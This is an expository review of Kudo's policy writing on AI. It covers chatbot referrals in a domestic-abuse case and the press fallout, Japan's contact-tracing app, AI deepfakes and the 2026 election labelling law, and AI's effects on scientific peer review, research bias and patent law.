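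Kudo published *AI相談・通報・事件報道をめぐる論点整理* (Kudo, 2026) on 29 May as ELSI NOTE 70, with the English title "From Private Trouble to Public Case". As she says at the start, the facts were still unsettled, and she relies on press reports. She examines each step in the chain of events separately.

#### The chatbot

Kudo sees chatbots as a valuable way for people to reach public help. Victims of violence at home often blame themselves and hesitate to tell anyone, particularly when the abuser controls them psychologically. A chatbot is anonymous and takes less courage to approach, so it may help them recognise abuse early. Young people already commonly turn to AI for help. *Japan confronts the dark side of its teenagers' AI addiction* (Ryall, 2026) cites a Cabinet Office study in which more than half of teenage girls had asked AI for advice about personal problems.

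Someone who only wanted to talk may set off events that she can't stop. Kudo agrees that users have a right to know that a centre may call the police, even against their wishes. But she rejects simply adding warnings to the chatbot's answers, because people in a crisis who already feel guilty may read a list of consequences and decide not to call. She prefers explanation in stages, which gives people the information without frightening them away at the start.

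#### The centre and the police

The centre reportedly called the police without asking the daughter what she wanted. Kudo explains that centres and police have worked more closely since a series of serious cases. Kudo analyses the decision as a trade-off between two errors. A false negative is a dangerous case that the centre treats as harmless, perhaps because the victim says she doesn't want help. A false positive is a less urgent case that the centre treats as dangerous, which can lead to public punishment of the people involved.

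An example with invented numbers shows why nobody can avoid both missed cases and false alarms. Suppose centres receive 10,000 calls, of which 200 are dangerous. A screening method that catches 90% of the dangerous calls and wrongly flags 10% of the others finds 180 dangerous cases, misses 20 and raises 980 false alarms. Fewer than one in six of the 1,160 flagged calls is dangerous. If staff make the screen more sensitive, so that it catches 95% of the dangerous calls but wrongly flags 20% of the others, it misses 10 fewer cases but raises 1,960 false alarms, 980 more than before.

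Kudo proposes changing priorities over time. At first, staff should concentrate on preventing false negatives, because death, injury and lasting trauma may be impossible to undo. A victim may also say that nothing is wrong out of fear, guilt or dependence on the abuser. Once she is safe, the centre has time to consider whether the alarm was false. It should then check the facts, ask what she wants, explain what has happened and offer psychological care. Without that care, she may believe that she destroyed her family or made a parent lose his job, and others who hear of it may decide not to ask for help.

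In the invented example, Kudo's approach would leave the number of false alarms at 980 but make each one less harmful, because a visit that ends with an explanation and an offer of support does much less damage than one reported in the newspapers.

The figures for abuse deaths partly support her priority at the start. The Children and Families Agency counted 77 children whose deaths from abuse came to light in fiscal 2024, 12 more than the year before, according to the welfare newspaper 福祉新聞's *24年度の虐待死77人 「心中」の名称変更へ〈こども家庭庁〉* (2026). Of these, 27 died in cases where a parent also committed suicide. Seventeen of the other 50 were babies who probably died within a day of birth and whose parents had no contact with medical institutions or similar services. A more sensitive screen would not find families that never come to anyone's attention, which is an argument for Kudo's other aim of making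 help easier to seek.

#### The police and the press

Kudo accepts that the arrest of a prominent man was a matter of public interest and that the media were entitled to report it. She objects to the way unconfirmed details circulated in a form that invited abuse. She says that nobody could conclude at the time that investigators had leaked the story, although such leaks are common in Japan and the public often starts punishing a person before any legal proceedings begin.

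She asks news organisations to reconsider how they handle information from investigations, especially when a story may harm the person who asked for help. If later facts contradict the first report, they should publish a follow-up that examines the misunderstanding. She does not favour withholding the names of people the police arrest, because without them the public has difficulty checking whether the police are using their powers properly. She wants readers to understand that an arrest does not establish guilt.

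#### Social media

Some people online speculated about the father's character, and others accused the daughter of ruining him. Kudo points out that a person who seeks advice usually has no control over an arrest, the news coverage or an employer's reaction. Online abuse may make that person regret asking for help, and other victims who see it may choose to stay silent. Kudo calls for public education and support for people harmed by online abuse, but gives little detail on either.

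A few commenters and at least one journalist blamed the AI for making the affair bigger. In a *Nikkan Gendai* column of 9 June, Takao Saito declined to discuss the family because the facts were unclear, but wrote that he had to point out how frightening AI is. Kudo wrote before Saito, but her conclusion reads almost like an answer to this view. She recalls the scapegoat argument from the Mie case and says that the events of May raised some questions about AI and many that had nothing to do with it.

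### Would explanation in stages work?

Kudo does not say who should explain what. In one possible arrangement, the chatbot would give the telephone number and say in one sentence that the centre may act to keep a caller safe. The person who answers would first find out whether anyone is in immediate danger, then say that the centre sometimes involves the police. A caseworker would explain the rest once the caller was safe. The chatbot's message depends on a private company, and Kudo proposes no rule that would bind the company.

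Speed is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Miyagi Prefecture's *司法審査が児童相談所業務にもたらす変革について*, slides on how judicial review is changing the work of child guidance centres, describes a response in which psychologists, medical staff, police and other specialists share the work. One of them could talk to the caller while the others check that she is safe. The difficulty comes just before the centre calls the police. A frightened caller may hang up if staff explain too early, but if they explain only after sending officers, she learns what will happen and has no say in it.

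Kudo's order of priorities allows that drawback. Under her proposals the centre might still have called the police that evening without the daughter's agreement, and the improvement would have come afterwards. But the news broke about three and a half hours after the centre's call, leaving little time to check facts or arrange care. The second stage therefore depends heavily on press restraint, which a child guidance centre cannot control.

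Miyagi's slides also describe a new legal check. A judge now reviews decisions to place a child in temporary protection, which the administration used to make alone. This review could catch some false positives, but it doesn't cover calls to the police. The daughter was also 18, above the normal age limit for temporary protection.

On 15 June prosecutors decided not to charge the father (*Saitama Shimbun*, 2026), and police had recommended leniency. This does not prove that the centre's call was a false positive, because a child guidance centre has to judge whether someone may be in danger that night, not whether to bring charges, and it has far less information than prosecutors do.

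There appears to be no published reply to Kudo's note and no policy change that the government has linked to it. On 9 June, while speaking about suicide prevention, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to make sure that children who send out an SOS reach support, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *こども政策推進会議* (2026). The Children and Families Agency also plans to begin setting up a 24-hour advice service next fiscal year, mainly to reach pregnant women. Both would make help easier to find, but neither deals with what happens to a caller afterwards.

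### An earlier example: the contact-tracing app

Kishimoto and Kudo had taken a similar approach six years earlier, in spring 2020, when the government was preparing a smartphone app to tell people that they had been near someone with COVID-19. Kudo was then a senior researcher at the PHP Research Institute, a think tank, and a visiting member of the Osaka centre. With almost no official information available, she and Kishimoto published a list of questions on 30 April to help people decide whether to download the app. The list became ELSI NOTE 4, whose title they translated as *10 perspectives on COVID-19 Contact-Confirming Application (COCOA)* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2020).

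The ten points ask users to:

1. confirm the app's purpose;
2. make sure that using it is voluntary;
3. learn what a "close contact" notification means and how accurate it is;
4. understand what the app can and cannot do;
5. find out how it uses their data;
6. check that the data is secure;
7. know who can see which data;
8. check what provision there is for people who cannot use the app;
9. know what to do after a notification;
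10. check whether independent experts review it.

Only some of these concern the software. The second, for instance, covers an employer who forces staff to install the app, or a shop that turns away customers without it. The third involves the same two errors as the child protection cases, since the app might alert someone who had not been exposed or fail to alert someone who had. Kishimoto and Kudo noted that data from health centres could improve the app's accuracy but might increase the risk to privacy. They asked, under the ninth, whether worried people would rush to hospitals and whether anyone would be available to advise them.

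On 12 May they added three recommendations in *接触確認アプリとELSIに関する10の視点と3の提言 Ver.0.9* (2020). The government should state the app's purpose clearly, publish a review of the app and the systems connected to it, and consider public education and safeguards against discrimination. In a third version on 18 June, the day before the app's release, they compared the list with the official documents. In a talk that September, Kishimoto rated three of the thirteen items as met, six as partly met and four as unmet. The government had dealt with many of the questions about the technology itself, but a considerable number about its surroundings and what would happen after release were still open.

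## Elections and scientific research

Kudo wrote about elections before she turned to contact tracing or child protection. Her chapter on AI and the electoral system appeared in *AI and the Constitution* in 2018, and in July 2026 she lectured at Tohoku University on AI in scientific research. She treats the two subjects separately, but voters and scientists both rely on information they cannot fully check themselves, and AI has made false but convincing material easy to produce.

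### The election chapter

According to Yokota, the chapter's argument opens with an imagined election in which the two sides fight each other with fakes. The scenario is modelled on the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy was accused of improperly obtaining personal data and using it to sway American voters in 2016.

Kudo describes how campaigns use such data for micro-targeting, sending different messages to small groups of voters according to what software predicts about them. The software can also guess a person's political opinions from other facts, which gets around rules on collecting personal information. As campaigns rely less on messages that everyone sees, voters have less in common to argue about.

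She also doubts the "marketplace of ideas" theory that free debate will weed out falsehoods. Some of the false stories that favoured Donald Trump in 2016 came from Macedonia, and fake news is partly an entertainment business, so a story can succeed without being true. If AI mass-produces such stories, fact-checkers will fall further behind.

The marketplace theory assumes that people can judge claims for themselves and know what will make them happy. Kudo calls these assumptions fictions, but she doesn't conclude that elections lose their legitimacy. She argues that because real people fall short of this ideal, the law has to build institutions that support it. The secret ballot, which is not her example, does this by protecting voters from pressure, so that their choice is closer to being their own. She admits that a world without self-determination is attractive in some ways, but warns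 that it could be worse than the election full of fakes she describes at the start.

When Yokota presented the book to a study group on local law and politics, some members objected that the public sphere and the marketplace of ideas were ideals that did not match real society, or at least Japanese society. Yokota found an answer in Kudo's chapter, where Kudo already accepted that the ideal differs from the facts. That is a good defence of having the ideal, but it doesn't establish which institutions would bring Japanese elections closer to it.

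Social media platforms are one candidate. They can push false stories down the page or remind people to vote. Supporters call this a "nudge", which steers people towards a better choice but leaves them free to make another. Critics call it "digital gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Few people would object if a platform reminded all its users to vote, which may raise turnout. But if it reminded only the users who probably support one party, it could change the result without publishing anything false.

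Kudo finds that Japan's constitution does not describe a proper election precisely enough to limit such methods. She discusses "meta-self-determination", the idea that people should be able to choose the systems that shape their choices. This might mean letting users pick between several ways of ranking their news. She also notes difficulties, including deciding who would provide the choice and what remedy people would have if a company refused.

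In *AI in Politics* (Kudo, 2019), an article for a Keio University magazine, Kudo predicted that video would soon become the main battlefield, because deepfakes could imitate a politician's mouth movements and voice quickly and cheaply. She listed five responses: Germany's 2017 law on social media content, voluntary rules by companies, fact-checking, ratings of news sources, and software that detects altered recordings.

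The article also considers AI inside government. Kudo was fairly relaxed about software that helps officials apply rules or gather evidence for a bill, but she objected to letting it replace debate among elected representatives. Parliament may have to divide money between medical care for the elderly, help for unemployed young people and science, and there is no common measure for comparing them. Voters can hold a government responsible for a failed policy only if somebody has explained the reasons for it.

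### The 2026 election law

As of June 2025, the Diet had not taken effective steps against the misleading posts that circulated during the 2024 lower house election and the races for governor in Tokyo and Hyogo, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Political parties scrambling to see social media effectively after elections across Japan* (2025). In the introduction to her Tohoku slides, Kudo shows a session that the upper house's Commission on the Constitution held on 4 June. The slide gives only the session's name, date and web source, so it does not establish that she testified, and no statement from that day can be attributed to her.

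The lower house's equivalent commission discussed the subject in November. Its former chairman, Yukio Edano, reported on a visit to Britain, Germany and the EU to study fact-checking and limits on political advertising, and members from both sides called for tighter rules on platforms (Jiji Press, *Japan Panel Lawmakers Urge Tighter Social Media Biz Rules*, 2025). Six ruling and opposition parties submitted legislation on 24 June 2026 (Jiji Press, *Ruling, Opposition Parties Submit Bills on Social Media Use*, 2026), and a lower house committee approved it the next day.

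Under the amendment, anyone who distributes online campaign material containing an image or video made or altered with AI must make sure viewers see a label saying so. The duty also covers material meant to stop a candidate from winning, if it goes out between the official start of the campaign and polling day. The internal affairs ministry's outline exempts minor edits, as well as drawings and animation that nobody would mistake for real footage. The rules apply to elections called on or after 1 March 2027.

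A person who posts a realistic AI video of a candidate taking a bribe during the campaign will therefore have to label it. A cartoon of the same scene, an invented written story and a fake voice recording without pictures need no label. Under a separate clause, people must not damage the fairness of an election by spreading false or distorted claims about candidates in any format. But the amendment contains no penalty for leaving out a label. Parties and candidates with reputations to protect will probably comply, but an anonymous author abroad who writes for advertising money, like those in Macedonia, has little reason to.

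Labels fit Kudo's argument fairly well, because they give voters a fact they need and let them judge for themselves. They also address the technology she warned about in 2019. They do nothing about micro-targeting, because a campaign can send a truthful message, which needs no label, only to voters whom software has identified as anxious.

Large platforms will have to reduce the harm from illegal, false or distorted information that could make an election unfair. The internal affairs minister will issue guidelines, and the companies must report each year on their measures. They can largely choose these measures themselves, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *Japan* (2026), which summarises a *Nikkei* report. The duty is legally binding, but most of its content will come from soft law.

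The arrangement does not settle Kudo's question about nudges and gerrymandering. A platform that lowers the ranking of a false story complies with the law, but voters cannot easily see what else the same change has pushed down. The yearly reports may help outsiders find out afterwards. Meta-self-determination might require platforms to offer users a choice of ranking systems, but the amendment does not.

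### Japan's AI for Science policy

The government calls its policy of building AI into scientific research "AI for Science". Kudo organised her Tohoku lecture around one passage in the national science and technology plan that the Cabinet adopted on 27 March. The plan aims to make research more productive, free scientists for creative work and keep producing trustworthy results. It also aims for "strategic autonomy", meaning that Japan should not depend too heavily on other countries.

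Kudo distinguishes research in which people use AI for individual steps, such as searching the literature or analysing data, from research in which AI runs the whole cycle of choosing a hypothesis, testing it and using the result to choose the next. Kudo puts two question marks after the phrase "fifth paradigm", which some people use to describe AI-driven research, the first four paradigms of science being experiment, theory, computer simulation and the analysis of large datasets.

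Kudo thinks Japan started using AI in science fairly early. In 2024 the education ministry made self-driving research a strategic goal, and the national research institute RIKEN began developing foundation models for science. The United States had begun earlier, with a 2018 defence research project on extracting scientific knowledge automatically. In November 2025 the US government launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme to double the productivity and influence of American science and technology within ten years. Companies taking part include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. The programme's backers compare it to the Apollo programme, and Kudo links it to the shock that the Chinese company DeepSeek caused in January 2025.

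Japan announced in June 2026 that it would be the mission's first international partner. The two countries plan to spend $1 billion over five years, half of it from Japan. Researchers from each country will be able to use the other's computers, including RIKEN's Fugaku supercomputer, on the same terms as local researchers.

The partnership conflicts slightly with strategic autonomy. In her slides, Kudo put Chinese AI models a few months behind American ones, and those of Japan, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates one to two years behind. Japanese scientists therefore have good reason to want American technology, but relying on it creates the kind of foreign dependence that Kudo listed as a risk in her December 2024 procurement slides. Equal access to computers reduces that risk only while the agreement lasts.

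### Peer review under strain

Kudo questions two of the plan's promises, creative work for researchers and trustworthy results. Her evidence on trustworthiness comes mostly from AI research, where the number of papers has grown rapidly. Conferences choose papers through peer review, in which other researchers judge each submission. Reviewers now have more work, and some leave it to a chatbot.

According to Kudo's slides, 21% of reviews at the 2026 ICLR conference, or about 15,899, were judged to be entirely AI-generated. She doesn't name the detection method or give its error rate, and detectors sometimes mistake human writing for AI. Still, the figures imply a total of about 75,700 reviews, so wrongly flagging 1% of human reviews would explain fewer than 800 of the cases. A review written by AI may be sound, but authors cannot assume that a human expert has read their paper.

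Kudo reports a related failure at NeurIPS 2025, another leading AI conference. There, 53 accepted papers contained a total of 100 invented citations, although three to five reviewers had read each paper. She puts the proportion at about 1%, apparently of accepted papers. An invented citation does not prove that a paper's results are wrong, but anyone can check for one by searching for the cited work, so reviewers who miss it may well miss errors that are harder to find. Kudo asks whether errors in the main text are also increasing, and cites a 2025 study by Federico Bianchi and colleagues that used a language model to look for them.

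Organisers have begun to respond. NeurIPS 2026 is testing the benefits and risks of AI-assisted reviewing in a large randomised trial. ICML 2026 requires everyone who submits a paper to review others. In May 2026 the preprint server arXiv set out a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain invented references or obvious traces of careless AI use. ICML's rule should provide more reviewers, but some will be unwilling and most likely to hand the work to a chatbot. The NeurIPS trial may be more useful in the long run because it could show when AI assistance improves a review.

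### How bias could narrow research

AI can also affect which research people notice. Models learn from papers scientists have already cited, so they tend to recommend famous authors and highly cited work and miss unusual ideas. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, in which people who already have recognition receive more.

Two papers on a disease may be equally useful even if one has 500 citations and the other has five. If an AI research assistant recommends the first to most readers, they will cite it, and the next version of the program will learn from those citations, so the gap will keep growing. Kudo warns that funders who use such tools may, without quite realising it, let AI determine which methods and researchers count as important.

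Her diagram of the wider danger shows AI extending what humans know, but a heavily biased system extending it less, or in a distorted direction. She labels the diagram a provisional sketch, and it doesn't measure the effect. Missing data could worsen existing inequalities in the same way. For example, a model trained on a small group of patients may fit that group very closely and fail on everyone else, which also makes its results hard to reproduce.

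### Would researchers enjoy being editors?

Kudo asks whether AI for Science, with its promise of creative work, has chosen the wrong target. She quotes a Japanese study group on metascience, the study of how research works, which suggested in May 2026 that AI should first help with research administration. Grant applications, reports and conference planning take up much of researchers' time, and institutes are short of staff. The suggestion resembles the government's turn to transcription software in child protection.

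If AI takes over the research as well, Kudo expects that scientists may become editors of papers they no longer write. Every researcher would be a principal investigator, the person who directs a laboratory. "But is that fun?" she asks. She does not answer, but people who became scientists because they like solving problems may not stay to supervise a machine that solves them. Students could also lose the routine work that teaches them to judge results.

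Her last concern is prediction without understanding. Suppose a model correctly picks nine out of ten compounds that kill a bacterium, but nobody can explain how. A drug company could still use the predictions, but researchers would have trouble knowing when the model was about to fail, perhaps on a new strain. Scientists have traditionally valued explanations of how things work, and Kudo asks whether they will now accept a black box. Engineers are developing ways to explain AI's results, but she thinks scientists may care less about explanations as the predictions become more useful. She cites the philosopher Makoto Kureha, who argues that if AI is undermining institutions designed for human researchers, people should rebuild those institutions.

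### Can AI be an inventor?

Kudo said in the lecture that AI was unlikely to "invent" things entirely on its own in the near term. She made the point while discussing the 2024 Nobel Prizes, which honoured work on protein structures and neural networks. She then showed pages from the Japan Patent Office's April 2025 paper for the patent subcommittee she sits on.

Her forecast affects which legal problem is most urgent. Japanese patent law assumes a human inventor, and in January 2025 the Intellectual Property High Court ruled against an application that named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. If a chemist asks a model for possible drugs, chooses one and works out how to make it, the Patent Office can still ask whether the chemist contributed enough to count as the inventor. If the model did all of this alone, there would be no human inventor to name. The company could lose the patent,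 or be tempted to name an employee who did not do the work. As long as Kudo is right, the main task is to decide how much human contribution is enough, and lawmakers have more time to consider inventions with no human inventor.

Her forecast matters less for mathematics, because a proof is not a patentable invention, even when an AI system produces it without human help. Japan's Patent Act defines an invention as a technical idea that uses the laws of nature, which excludes mathematical theorems.

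A new method of calculation is a harder case. If an AI system finds a way to multiply large tables of numbers in fewer steps, the method itself is mathematics, but a chip or program that uses it for a technical purpose might qualify for a patent. The engineers who designed that product could be its inventors, even though the AI supplied the central idea.
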